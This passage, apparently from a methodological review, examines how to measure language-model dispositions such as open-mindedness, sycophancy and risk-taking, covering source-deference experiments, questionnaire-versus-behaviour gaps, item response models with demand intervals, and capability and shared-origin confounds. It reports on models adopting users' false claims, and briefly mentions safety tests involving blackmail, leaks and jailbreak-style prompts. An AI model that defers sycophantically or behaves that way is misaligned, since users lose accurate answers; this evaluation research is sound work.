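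*Who Flips?* held direction fixed and varied the arguments' length and claimed authorship. Lengthening the arguments from one sentence to ten barely changed the average flip rate. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The arguments were the same, so better reasoning cannot explain that increase.

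The most informative study so far, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), inserted a claim about the answer to a factual question and varied who made the claim and how reliable that source seemed. Models followed a false claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from a source that seemed credible. The higher the source's stated record of accuracy, the more often models followed the claim. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so a tendency to please the user is unlikely to be the main cause.

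In a comparison where the claim was correct for half the questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. If following the credible source counts as a hit and following the user as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet. Opus is much less sycophantic, but mostly because it changes its answers less often, whether the claim comes from a user or a credible source. Prompts that discouraged deference to users also made models less willing to follow reliable sources.

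These claims had different levels of apparent backing but came without arguments, so the experiment tests whether models weigh sources, not whether they recognise a good argument.

### An instruction to be open-minded

If a questionnaire and a behavioural test measure the same disposition, an instruction that changes one should change the other. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) assigned three models open-mindedness levels from 1 to 5. They then gave the models the open-mindedness items from the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire that they do not claim is valid for language models. Separately, they gave each model a belief about an ethical case, showed it a counterargument and asked whether it had changed its mind.

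Both measures generally rose with the assigned level, but they ranked the models differently. The table also includes results from a related experiment, in which a model at level 5 started with the better-supported belief and debated one opponent for four rounds.

| | Questionnaire, level 1 | Questionnaire, level 3 | Questionnaire, level 5 | Debates in which it changed its belief, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
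| Llama-3.3 | 30 | 77 | 71 | 15% |
| Phi-4 | 3 | 40 | 56 | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 57 | 53 | 0% |

On the questionnaire, Llama-3.3 scored as the most open-minded model at every level, but Phi-4 changed its beliefs more often at the two highest levels. GPT-4o-mini scored close to Phi-4 at level 5 but never changed its belief in these debates. So the questionnaire can show that an instruction had some effect on a given model, but a score of 55 does not mean the same thing for different models.

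The instruction made models more likely to abandon the better-supported belief as well as the worse one. In terms of the control above, it lowered c but may not have raised d′.

### Self-reports and behaviour more widely

Research on other traits has found similar results with larger samples. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five traits, then tasks involving risk, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed their sycophancy (0.03).

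Human personality traits may be the wrong terms for describing language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new questionnaire items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The models' answers were highly consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93 on all five resulting scales. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, the average correlation between self-report and rating was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity (0.40) and slightly negative for deference (−0.10).

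Noise in the human ratings explains little of this, because correcting for it left four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. With 25 models, each correlation is uncertain, but the upper end of the confidence interval for their average is only 0.18. One scale, for how helpfully a model adapts to the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models and at 0.18 with ratings by people, so an evaluator who used only models as judges would have thought it valid.

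*ActTraitBench* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to agree with statements that contradict each other, which can make the usual reliability statistics misleadingly high. Contreras cites a 2024 study in which models' answers became more socially desirable as the questionnaire went on, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, with larger shifts in more capable models. A disposition score with that bias would partly measure capability, which it is supposed to exclude.

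### Whether a questionnaire can do the job

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) make the best case for questionnaires in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They argue that earlier studies asked about traits too broad to predict any particular act, even in people. They instead asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task, such as a card game with risky choices. They varied the sampling settings and system prompts and correlated answers with behaviour within each model, so differences in ability between models could not produce the correlations. The table shows the average correlations.

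| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three behaviours, the average within one conversation was 0.40, about as high as for people. Big Five questions predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. The result for honesty also held fairly well in a fresh conversation, which suggests some self-reports reflect a stable property of the model.

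For sycophancy, the behaviour nearest to open-mindedness, the correlation between self-description and behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. Models described themselves fairly similarly in shared and separate conversations (r = 0.59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (r = −0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had primed the behaviour, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to follow it. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. For implicit bias, the relation was stable but reversed, so stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

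A questionnaire is therefore not an adequate measure of open-mindedness in a language model. It is inexpensive to run and can show that a prompt has had an effect, and specific questions may be useful for a few behaviours, such as reporting confidence. But evaluators usually want to know how a model will behave in conversations that don't begin with a questionnaire, and there is almost no evidence that questionnaire answers predict sycophancy or deference in those conversations. Counting how often a model changes its stance does measure behaviour, but without a control for argument quality, it cannot distinguish open-mindedness from being easily swayed.

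## Placing a propensity on a scale

A count of how often a language model changes its stance depends on which issues the evaluator chose. Item response models are meant to remove this dependence by placing the test questions, or items, on the same scale as the test takers. Psychologists developed these models mainly to measure abilities, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have adapted them to measure propensities.

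### Ability and difficulty

The standard equation for ability is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The slope a shows how sharply the item separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability.

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If the item's slope is 1, a model has a 73% chance when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and a 27% chance when it is one unit below. If the slope is 3, these chances become 95% and 5%. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) also describes a simpler version, the Rasch model, which gives every item the same slope.

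In either version, more ability never lowers the chance of success, so neither fits a propensity that a model can have too much of.

### A limit on each side

Voudouris and colleagues point out that too much honesty can be as unsafe as too little on some tasks, so the curve for a propensity may rise and then fall. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues produce such a curve by giving each item a demand interval, the range of a propensity within which a test taker is likely to succeed. If the interval runs from b_l to b_u, the simplest formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

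σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

This lowers the highest possible chance of success on items with narrow intervals. With a slope of 1, the maximum is 67% for the interval [−2, 1] and only 39% for [0, 1]. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain why this is wrong, using the example of a system that must choose the pot containing more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red does. The first item has a narrower interval, but an unbiased system should get both right every time.

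Their final formula corrects for this:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r = (b_u − b_l)/2 is half the width of the interval and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance exactly 1 at the midpoint. Using a′ in place of a makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals, so that it still falls to roughly one half at the limits.

For the interval [−2, 1] and a slope of 1, r is 1.5, a′ is e^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.95 and σ(a′r)² is about 0.90. A model at the upper limit, θ = 1, has a chance of σ(5.84) × σ(0) / 0.90 = 0.997 × 0.5 / 0.90 ≈ 0.55. The table gives the chance at other positions.

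| Position of the model (θ) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.14 |
| −2 (lower limit) | 0.55 |
| −0.5 (midpoint) | 1 |
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 (upper limit) | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.02 |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that with a slope of 1, the chance at the limits always lies between 0.50 and 0.57.

The ability model is the special case of this formula with no upper limit, where a test taker cannot have too much of the propensity. As the upper limit b_u grows, the interval widens, so 1/r approaches 0 and a′ approaches a. The falling curve and the divisor both approach 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the two-parameter model with b_l as the difficulty. In the example, a model at θ = 2 has a 14% chance of success when the upper limit is 1 and a 98% chance when there is no upper limit.

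### Setting the intervals

An item's interval must be set independently of the results, or the formula would only redescribe them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and ultracrepidarianism (giving answers beyond what one knows). Each rubric describes levels from −3 to +3, with examples. On the risk scale, +3 is extreme risk aversion and −3 is extreme risk seeking.

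They then had GPT-4.1 read the rubric and annotate each item. It first identified the answer an unbiased agent would give. Starting from level 0, it worked down the scale, judging whether an agent at each level would still choose that answer more than half the time, and stopped at the first level where the agent would not. It then did the same going up from level 0.

One item offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the best choice is the $500. GPT-4.1 gave the item the interval [−1, +3]. An agent with a strong taste for risk would gamble, but a cautious agent would take the $500 however cautious it was.

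The formula has a small problem at the top of the scale. An annotation of +3 means that GPT-4.1 found no upper limit, but the formula treats +3 as the point where success has fallen to about one half. Taken literally, the formula gives an extremely cautious model only a 54% chance of choosing a guaranteed $500 over a guaranteed $400.

The four sets contain about 350 items each. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made them easy, so that failures would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of ability. Every item has three options. Two of them each match a different kind of bias, and the third matches neither. Some items still require skill. For example, a model that can't multiply $515 by 75.2% may choose the gamble without being risk-seeking.

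### Finding a model's position

Once the items have intervals, we can estimate a model's position on the scale by maximum likelihood, which finds the position that makes its right and wrong answers most probable. Suppose a model succeeds on items with intervals [−2, 1] and [−1, 3] and fails one with interval [−3, 0]. The probability of this pattern at any position is the product of the formula's probabilities for the three results.

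| Candidate position | Probability of these three results |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2% |
| 0 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 12% |

The best estimate is 0.6, but with only three items, a wide range of positions is plausible. Hundreds of items narrow that range, provided that the model passes some and fails others for reasons related to the propensity.

To test whether the estimates respond to a real change, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used seven graded prompts per scale to shift the propensities of 12 models. The prompts for risk ran from an "absolute and unconditional" preference for certainty (+3), through no preference (0), to an equally strong preference for the largest possible win (−3). They also tested each model without such a prompt, and only this condition measures the model's own tendency.

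The estimated positions usually rose with the prompted level. The correlation between the two was 0.9 or higher for 37 of the 48 combinations of model and scale. It was weakest for sociability, where it was 0.12 for Nemotron, a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

A high correlation shows that the estimates are in roughly the right order, but their values on the scale can still be wrong. In the table, the correlation on the risk scale is 0.98 for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and 0.95 for Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

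| Prompted level | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (extreme taste for risk) | −2.13 | −0.27 |
| −2 | −1.90 | −0.90 |
| −1 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.33 |
| +1 | 0.77 | 2.82 |
| +2 | 2.09 | 3.03 |
| +3 (extreme aversion to risk) | 2.22 | 3.30 |
| No prompt | 0.78 | −2.79 |

The results for Llama 3.2 are hard to believe as a measure of its attitude to risk. It scores as far more risk-seeking with no prompt than when told to seek risk unconditionally. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe it as extremely risk-seeking by default, but a small model may also fail these items because it can't calculate which option is worth more. The formula has no term for ability, so it attributes every failure to bias.

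Some estimates are also too uncertain to interpret. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, leans towards introversion, but their estimate is −0.94 with a standard error of 1.96, so the data are compatible with a lean in either direction. When they told o1 to be extremely reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge, the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, evidently because any sufficiently low position fitted its answers about equally well.

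Another difficulty is that the prompts are almost instructions for answering the items. Under the prompt for strong risk aversion (+2), the model should take the safer option unless the risky one has more than double its expected value or the safe option guarantees a significant loss. A model that follows this rule will score high on the risk scale, as would anyone good at arithmetic who was given the same rule. The experiment shows that the scale can detect a tendency imposed by a prompt, but not that a model's unprompted position is stable or would be similar on a second set of items.

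### Does the propensity improve prediction?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They used 360 questions, each with a passage. For half of them, the passage contained the answer, and for the other half, the correct response was that the question could not be answered. A model inclined to overclaim should fail the unanswerable questions, and an overcautious one should fail the answerable ones.

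The researchers used GPT-4.1 to annotate the intervals for these questions, as they had for the earlier items. Each question also had 18 ratings of the abilities it demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict success from these annotations, and tested it on questions left out of the training.

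They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick at random one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows simple averages of the published figures for nine models, each prompted to be overcautious (−2), neutral (0) or overconfident (+2).

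| Prompted level | Ability demands only | With overclaiming | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.670 | 0.686 | 0.681 |
| 0 | 0.663 | 0.677 | 0.682 |
| +2 | 0.668 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

(The averages that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues print are up to 0.02 higher and don't match the nine models they list, but most of the gains are similar.)

Adding the annotation for overclaiming raised the average from 0.667 to 0.683, so the predictor ranked about 16 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. The annotation improved predictions in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and prompt and worsened them in eight. Annotations for the other three propensities added nothing on average. This is reassuring because a preference for red, for example, has no obvious bearing on whether a passage contains an answer.

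These questions suited the purpose unusually well. For a stricter test, the researchers used six benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, including the LSAT (the American law school entrance test) and a civil service examination. They annotated every question for risk aversion, sociability and overclaiming, and repeated the comparison with 12 models.

When the predictor had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding the propensities raised its AUROC by only 0.0015 (p = 0.38), which is indistinguishable from chance. When it predicted results on a benchmark it had never seen, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068, assuming the models are independent), and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models.

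Evaluators usually need to predict performance on unseen benchmarks, where ability ratings do worst. The 18 ratings come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. A single predictor for 15 models, using these ratings and a rating of how hard each answer is to guess, reached an average AUROC of 0.838 on familiar benchmarks but 0.735 on unseen ones.

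Romero-Alvarado and colleagues left out the rating for guessing, which Zhou and colleagues found to be the second most useful of their 19 ratings. If the propensity annotations happen to differ between multiple-choice and open questions, they could have supplied some of the missing information. Including the rating for guessing in both predictors would settle whether they did.

The two-sided interval seems to contain more information than a single number. When the researchers replaced each interval for overclaiming with its midpoint, the AUROC on the 360 questions fell by 0.012 to 0.017, depending on how they rounded, which is nearly the whole gain. A midpoint of 0 can mean that only a perfectly balanced model will succeed or that the propensity makes no difference, and the width of the interval distinguishes the two.

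### Annotations of items or traits of models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues state in their abstract that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks. Romero and colleagues likewise describe the added predictors as "estimated propensities". According to the method section, however, the added predictors were annotations of the questions and did not include a model's estimated position on a scale, θ.

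In the first test, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model and prompt, so θ would have been the same for every question and could not have helped distinguish the questions the model passed from those it failed.

The human studies tested whether, among people of similar ability, a disposition score helped a regression predict who would reason better. The test here predicts which questions a single model will get wrong. The first kind of study might help a manager choose between two equally skilled job candidates, and the second might help the manager decide which tasks not to give someone already hired.

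The gain in AUROC is still indirect evidence of a propensity. If knowing how strongly a question tempts an overconfident agent helps predict a model's failures, the model probably responds to that temptation. But the annotation may also reveal whether the question is answerable, because the annotator has to judge whether the passage contains the answer before deciding how much an agent can overclaim and still get the question right. A predictor given the annotation can then learn that a model does badly on unanswerable questions, whether the model is prone to overclaim or can't tell that the answer is missing.

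Zhou and colleagues show how a test of model traits could work. For each of 18 abilities, they subtract the question's demand from the model's ability and apply σ to the difference. They then average the 18 results and a term for guessing, giving extra weight to the weakest. Without further training, this calculation had an average AUROC of 0.757 across 15 models.

An evaluator could add one more term to it, the chance of success given by the two-sided formula, after estimating θ on the easy items. The models' propensities would have incremental validity if this term improved predictions on new questions and worked better than the same term with one θ for every model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have the estimates and annotated questions needed for such a test but do not report one.

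### The objection to item response models

Evaluators more often estimate difficulty from the results. They give many models the same items, record every success and failure, and find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the data. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular, because an item counts as difficult if many models fail it, and a model counts as able if it passes items that others fail. The estimates also don't show what makes an item hard, so a test designer can't learn from them how to write a harder one. Two items can have the same estimated difficulty even though one requires a long calculation and the other an obscure fact.

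The estimates also depend on which models are included. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to 0. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. Adding a fourth model three units above the best would raise the average to 1, and resetting it to 0 would move the original models to −2, −1 and 0, even though they haven't changed.

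That shift only relabels the scale, but adding models can also change the order. In the two-parameter model, items with steeper slopes count for more, and the slopes are estimated from the same results. Models also differ in which items favour them, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* points out. Adding a group of models that are good at programming could change how much the programming items count and reverse the order of two models whose answers haven't changed. Voudouris and colleagues think this means the numbers don't measure a disposition, since what one model would do can't depend on which others were tested.

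They object to estimating difficulty from results alone, but they accept item response models that rest on a theory. In working memory research, for example, people try to remember a list while reading distracting items. Theory predicts that the task is harder when the distractors are the same items in a different order, so researchers know which version should be harder before anyone takes the test.

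Much of this objection doesn't apply to annotated demands. The annotator uses a rubric to set an item's level before any model attempts it. The rubric describes what makes an item more demanding, and researchers can write new items to a chosen level. Each model's position also comes from its own answers alone, so testing other models doesn't change it. For example, to estimate logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is greater, calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand, and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

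However, the annotations are not fully independent of the models being evaluated, because a language model makes them. It may rate as hard the kinds of questions that language models often get wrong, which would bring back some of the circularity. It also makes mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues name as one limit on their predictions.

Voudouris and colleagues also want evaluators to choose features that cause the behaviour and to vary them systematically. The risk scale comes close, because anyone can calculate the gap in expected value between two options. The sociability scale relies on a judgement of how strongly a situation encourages socialising, and nobody has shown that levels 1 and 2 are as far apart as levels 2 and 3.

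The evidence for this approach comes from a small group of researchers. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, co-authored the objection, the ability ratings, the two-sided model and the test battery that extends that model.

### A battery of 28 propensities

Romero and colleagues released that battery in October 2026. It extends the method from four propensities to 28, which they sort by how close they think each is to an agent's core. The list starts with attitudes to risk and delay, then covers needs such as power and affiliation, the Big Five personality traits, and ways of influencing others, including altruism and narcissism. It ends with ten values, such as tradition and security.

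GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items from the rubrics, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels of one propensity. The target levels determined each item's intended interval, such as [−2, +3] for an item that only an agent at −3 should fail. GPT-5.1 then annotated the items without seeing these intervals. Its intervals matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

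The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the items had only six intended intervals, in equal numbers: [−3, 0], [−3, +1], [−3, +2], [−2, +3], [−1, +3] and [0, +3]. An annotator that answered [−2, +2] every time, without reading the items, would be within one level at both ends for four of the six intervals, or 67% of the items. Such an annotator would never match exactly, though, so GPT-5.1 was clearly responding to the items.

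Exact agreement also varied between scales, from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy. GPT-5.1 tended to extend the shortest intervals and trim the longest. These errors nearly cancel over the whole battery, but they would not in a set of mostly short intervals. If an item's true interval is [−2, 2], annotating it one level short, as [−2, 1], lowers the formula's predicted chance of success for a model at 2 from 54% to 14%.

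Agreement between two language models working from the same rubric shows that they read it similarly, but the intervals could still be wrong. Romero and colleagues say they have no ground truth to compare the intervals with. They also did not estimate any model's position on any of the 28 scales. Apart from earlier versions of a few scales, nobody has yet used the battery to measure a model in published work.

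None of the 28 scales is called persistence or checking. The nearest is conscientiousness, but it has only 72 items, while half of the scales have 420 each. Openness may be related to open-mindedness, and ultracrepidarianism may be related to answering without checking.

The format would be a poor fit for these dispositions in any case. Each item describes a situation and asks the model to choose between actions that begin with "You could". A model that chooses "You could run the tests again" expresses a preference for checking without checking anything. Questionnaire answers were a poor guide to what models did in other conversations, and choices between described actions may have the same weakness.

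### An interval for persistence

A better item would count what the agent does as it works. For example, an agent might be able to make up to 20 attempts at a task before it runs out of time for the rest of its work. An agent that stops too early is likely to fail, as is one that never moves on. The two-sided model describes this pattern, and the number of attempts can serve as the scale without needing a rubric or an annotator.

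The problem is that the lower limit depends on the agent's capability. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt needs seven attempts to bring its overall chance above one half, since 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%. An agent with a 30% chance needs only two. The interval is therefore [7, 20] for the weaker agent and [2, 20] for the stronger one on the same task.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model assumes that the interval depends only on the item. That is reasonable for a preference between red and blue, because the amount of bias that spoils a choice depends only on the money in the pots. It is less reasonable for persistence, because an agent that always makes four attempts is persistent enough if it is strong but gives up too soon if it is weak. The same applies to checking, because a model that makes fewer errors, or finds them on the first reading, needs fewer checks.

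An evaluator could allow for this by calculating each agent's limits from its estimated chance of success, using the same separate estimate that the stopping rule needs. The agent's position would still come from counting its own behaviour, but the interval would depend on its ability. An evaluator who used both the position and the interval to make a prediction would have to show that the position improves the prediction even when the agent's ability is already known.

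## Comparing models: general ability, shared origins and small samples

Psychologists studied whether thinking dispositions mattered by testing hundreds of people, controlling for ability in a regression and looking at what a disposition score added. An evaluator could do the same with language models. But models differ mainly in overall ability, most come from a handful of developers, and many of the studies described so far compared about twenty models or fewer.

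### One factor behind most benchmark scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, is almost as high (0.68) as the correlation between benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

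Principal component analysis condenses such a pattern by finding the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, this first component explains

share of variance = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If ten benchmarks correlate at 0.73, a single factor explains 76% of the variance. Actual analyses come close to this. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% and allows for up to two smaller factors. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component of a set of cognitive tests usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people. He found 90% for 19 language models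 on five benchmarks. Among the newest models, the share was 64% on four benchmarks, but that figure comes from only four models.

Part of the reason is that models, unlike people, are designed to outscore their predecessors. Krakauer makes this point and adds that developers train models on overlapping text from the internet and optimise for benchmarks they already know. Later models therefore tend to do better than early ones across tasks. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

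Improvement over time can make unrelated properties look related. Suppose a checking score and the number of office jobs a model completes are unrelated, except that newer models do better on both. If each correlates at 0.8 with release date, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

It also makes a new construct hard to recognise. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor that explains 81.5% of the variance in six domains of creative work across 83 models. This factor may just be general capability, which the researchers list among the threats to their result. It remained when they left out story-writing and when they resampled the models, but a general capability factor probably would too.

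### What remains after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the first component doesn't explain. In this analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured about half of the variance, and the second was barely larger than random data would produce. The second component gave high weights to tasks in which an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

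After accounting for general capability, the clearest remaining pattern was that results differed by developer. Benchmark totals can't show whether this reflects skills that Anthropic chose to train, habits such as persistence that help agents, or both.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents evidently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

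If developers train models to be both more skilled and more careful, skill and care will rise together, even though a developer could improve one without the other. A high correlation between a checking score and ability therefore makes the disposition to check hard to separate from ability in existing models, but it doesn't show that they are the same thing.

### Safety benchmarks and ability

The first large-scale test of this problem used safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety tests. Scores on many of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

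| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

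Higher scores mean safer behaviour. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and by that standard the benchmarks in the first three rows are not clearly distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while tests of propensities do not, but they warn against assuming that a new benchmark fits this pattern without measuring it.

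They class the negative correlations as low, because improving capability would not raise these safety scores. For discriminant validity, however, the sign does not matter. At a correlation of −0.67, capability predicts how a model ranks on sycophancy about as well as one capability benchmark typically predicts another, but in the opposite direction. Among these older models, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic, so a sycophancy score added less information to a capability score than one would expect from a measure of "propensity".

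The choice of formula can also affect how much a score reflects ability. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its success rate. It is zero for a model that answers half of its questions correctly and always reports 50% confidence, and also for one that answers 95% correctly and always reports 95%. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and each outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), gives the first model 0.25 and the second 0.05, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20 across chat models, while the Brier score correlated with it at 0.96.

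### Models are not independent cases

Unlike most participants in a psychology study, the models in an evaluation are often closely related. For example, a developer may release several sizes of one model or add image input to an older one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two Llama models, one built from the other's language model, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Across 349 models, having the same developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and having the same architecture by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

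Models from different developers can also be related. One model that did well on both questionnaires described earlier is a version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another company's model. It may have inherited tendencies from either. Counting developers therefore overstates how many independent cases a study has, and counting models overstates it more.

Research on panels of models that judge answers shows how large the overlap can be. If n judges make errors that correlate at ρ on average, the panel carries as much information as

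n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) had 21 judges with an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from one model family and 0.34 between families, so adding families helps but does not remove the problem. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and ignoring the overlap changed the result of a significance test in up to 28% of comparisons.

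This formula applies to votes on the same questions, so it does not give the effective number of models in a correlation between two traits. It does show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that models are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern using verdicts read from 15 models' internal activity instead of their text. The models' errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families.

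Models that structure their replies similarly also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similarly 38 models structured their replies to open-ended prompts. Pairs with less similar replies chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after controls for ability and for the meaning of the replies (average correlation −0.22). The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling models, because treating the pairs as independent would have made the result look far more certain than it was.

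Models from different developers differ in their propensities as well as their errors. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested about 40 models on two kinds of safety: avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests that come with prompts designed to get around a model's training. They adjusted the scores for ability, measured by two knowledge tests. Among developers with at least three models, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation on the first measure and 57% on the second. These figures are rough because there were so few models from each developer, but they are large enough that any study of propensities needs to take the developer into account.

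### What twenty models can show

Even with fully independent models, small samples leave correlations very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert the two results back. For a correlation of 0.5 across 17 models, z is 0.549 and the margin is 1.96 / √14 = 0.524. The limits of 0.025 and 1.073 convert back to correlations of 0.03 and 0.79. At one end the two properties are almost unrelated, and at the other they share more than 60% of their variance.

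| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Controlling for ability can make the result even less conclusive. Suppose a disposition and an outcome correlate at 0.5 across the 17 models, and each correlates at 0.6 with ability. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ 0.22, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.64. The control also removes only the part of ability that the score captures. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a reliability of 0.79 for such scores on one public leaderboard.

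Shared origins widen the interval again. If the 17 models came from six developers and each developer's models were interchangeable, the study would in effect have six cases, and the interval around 0.5 would run from −0.52 to 0.93. In a real sample of this kind, the effective number of cases would fall somewhere between six and 17.

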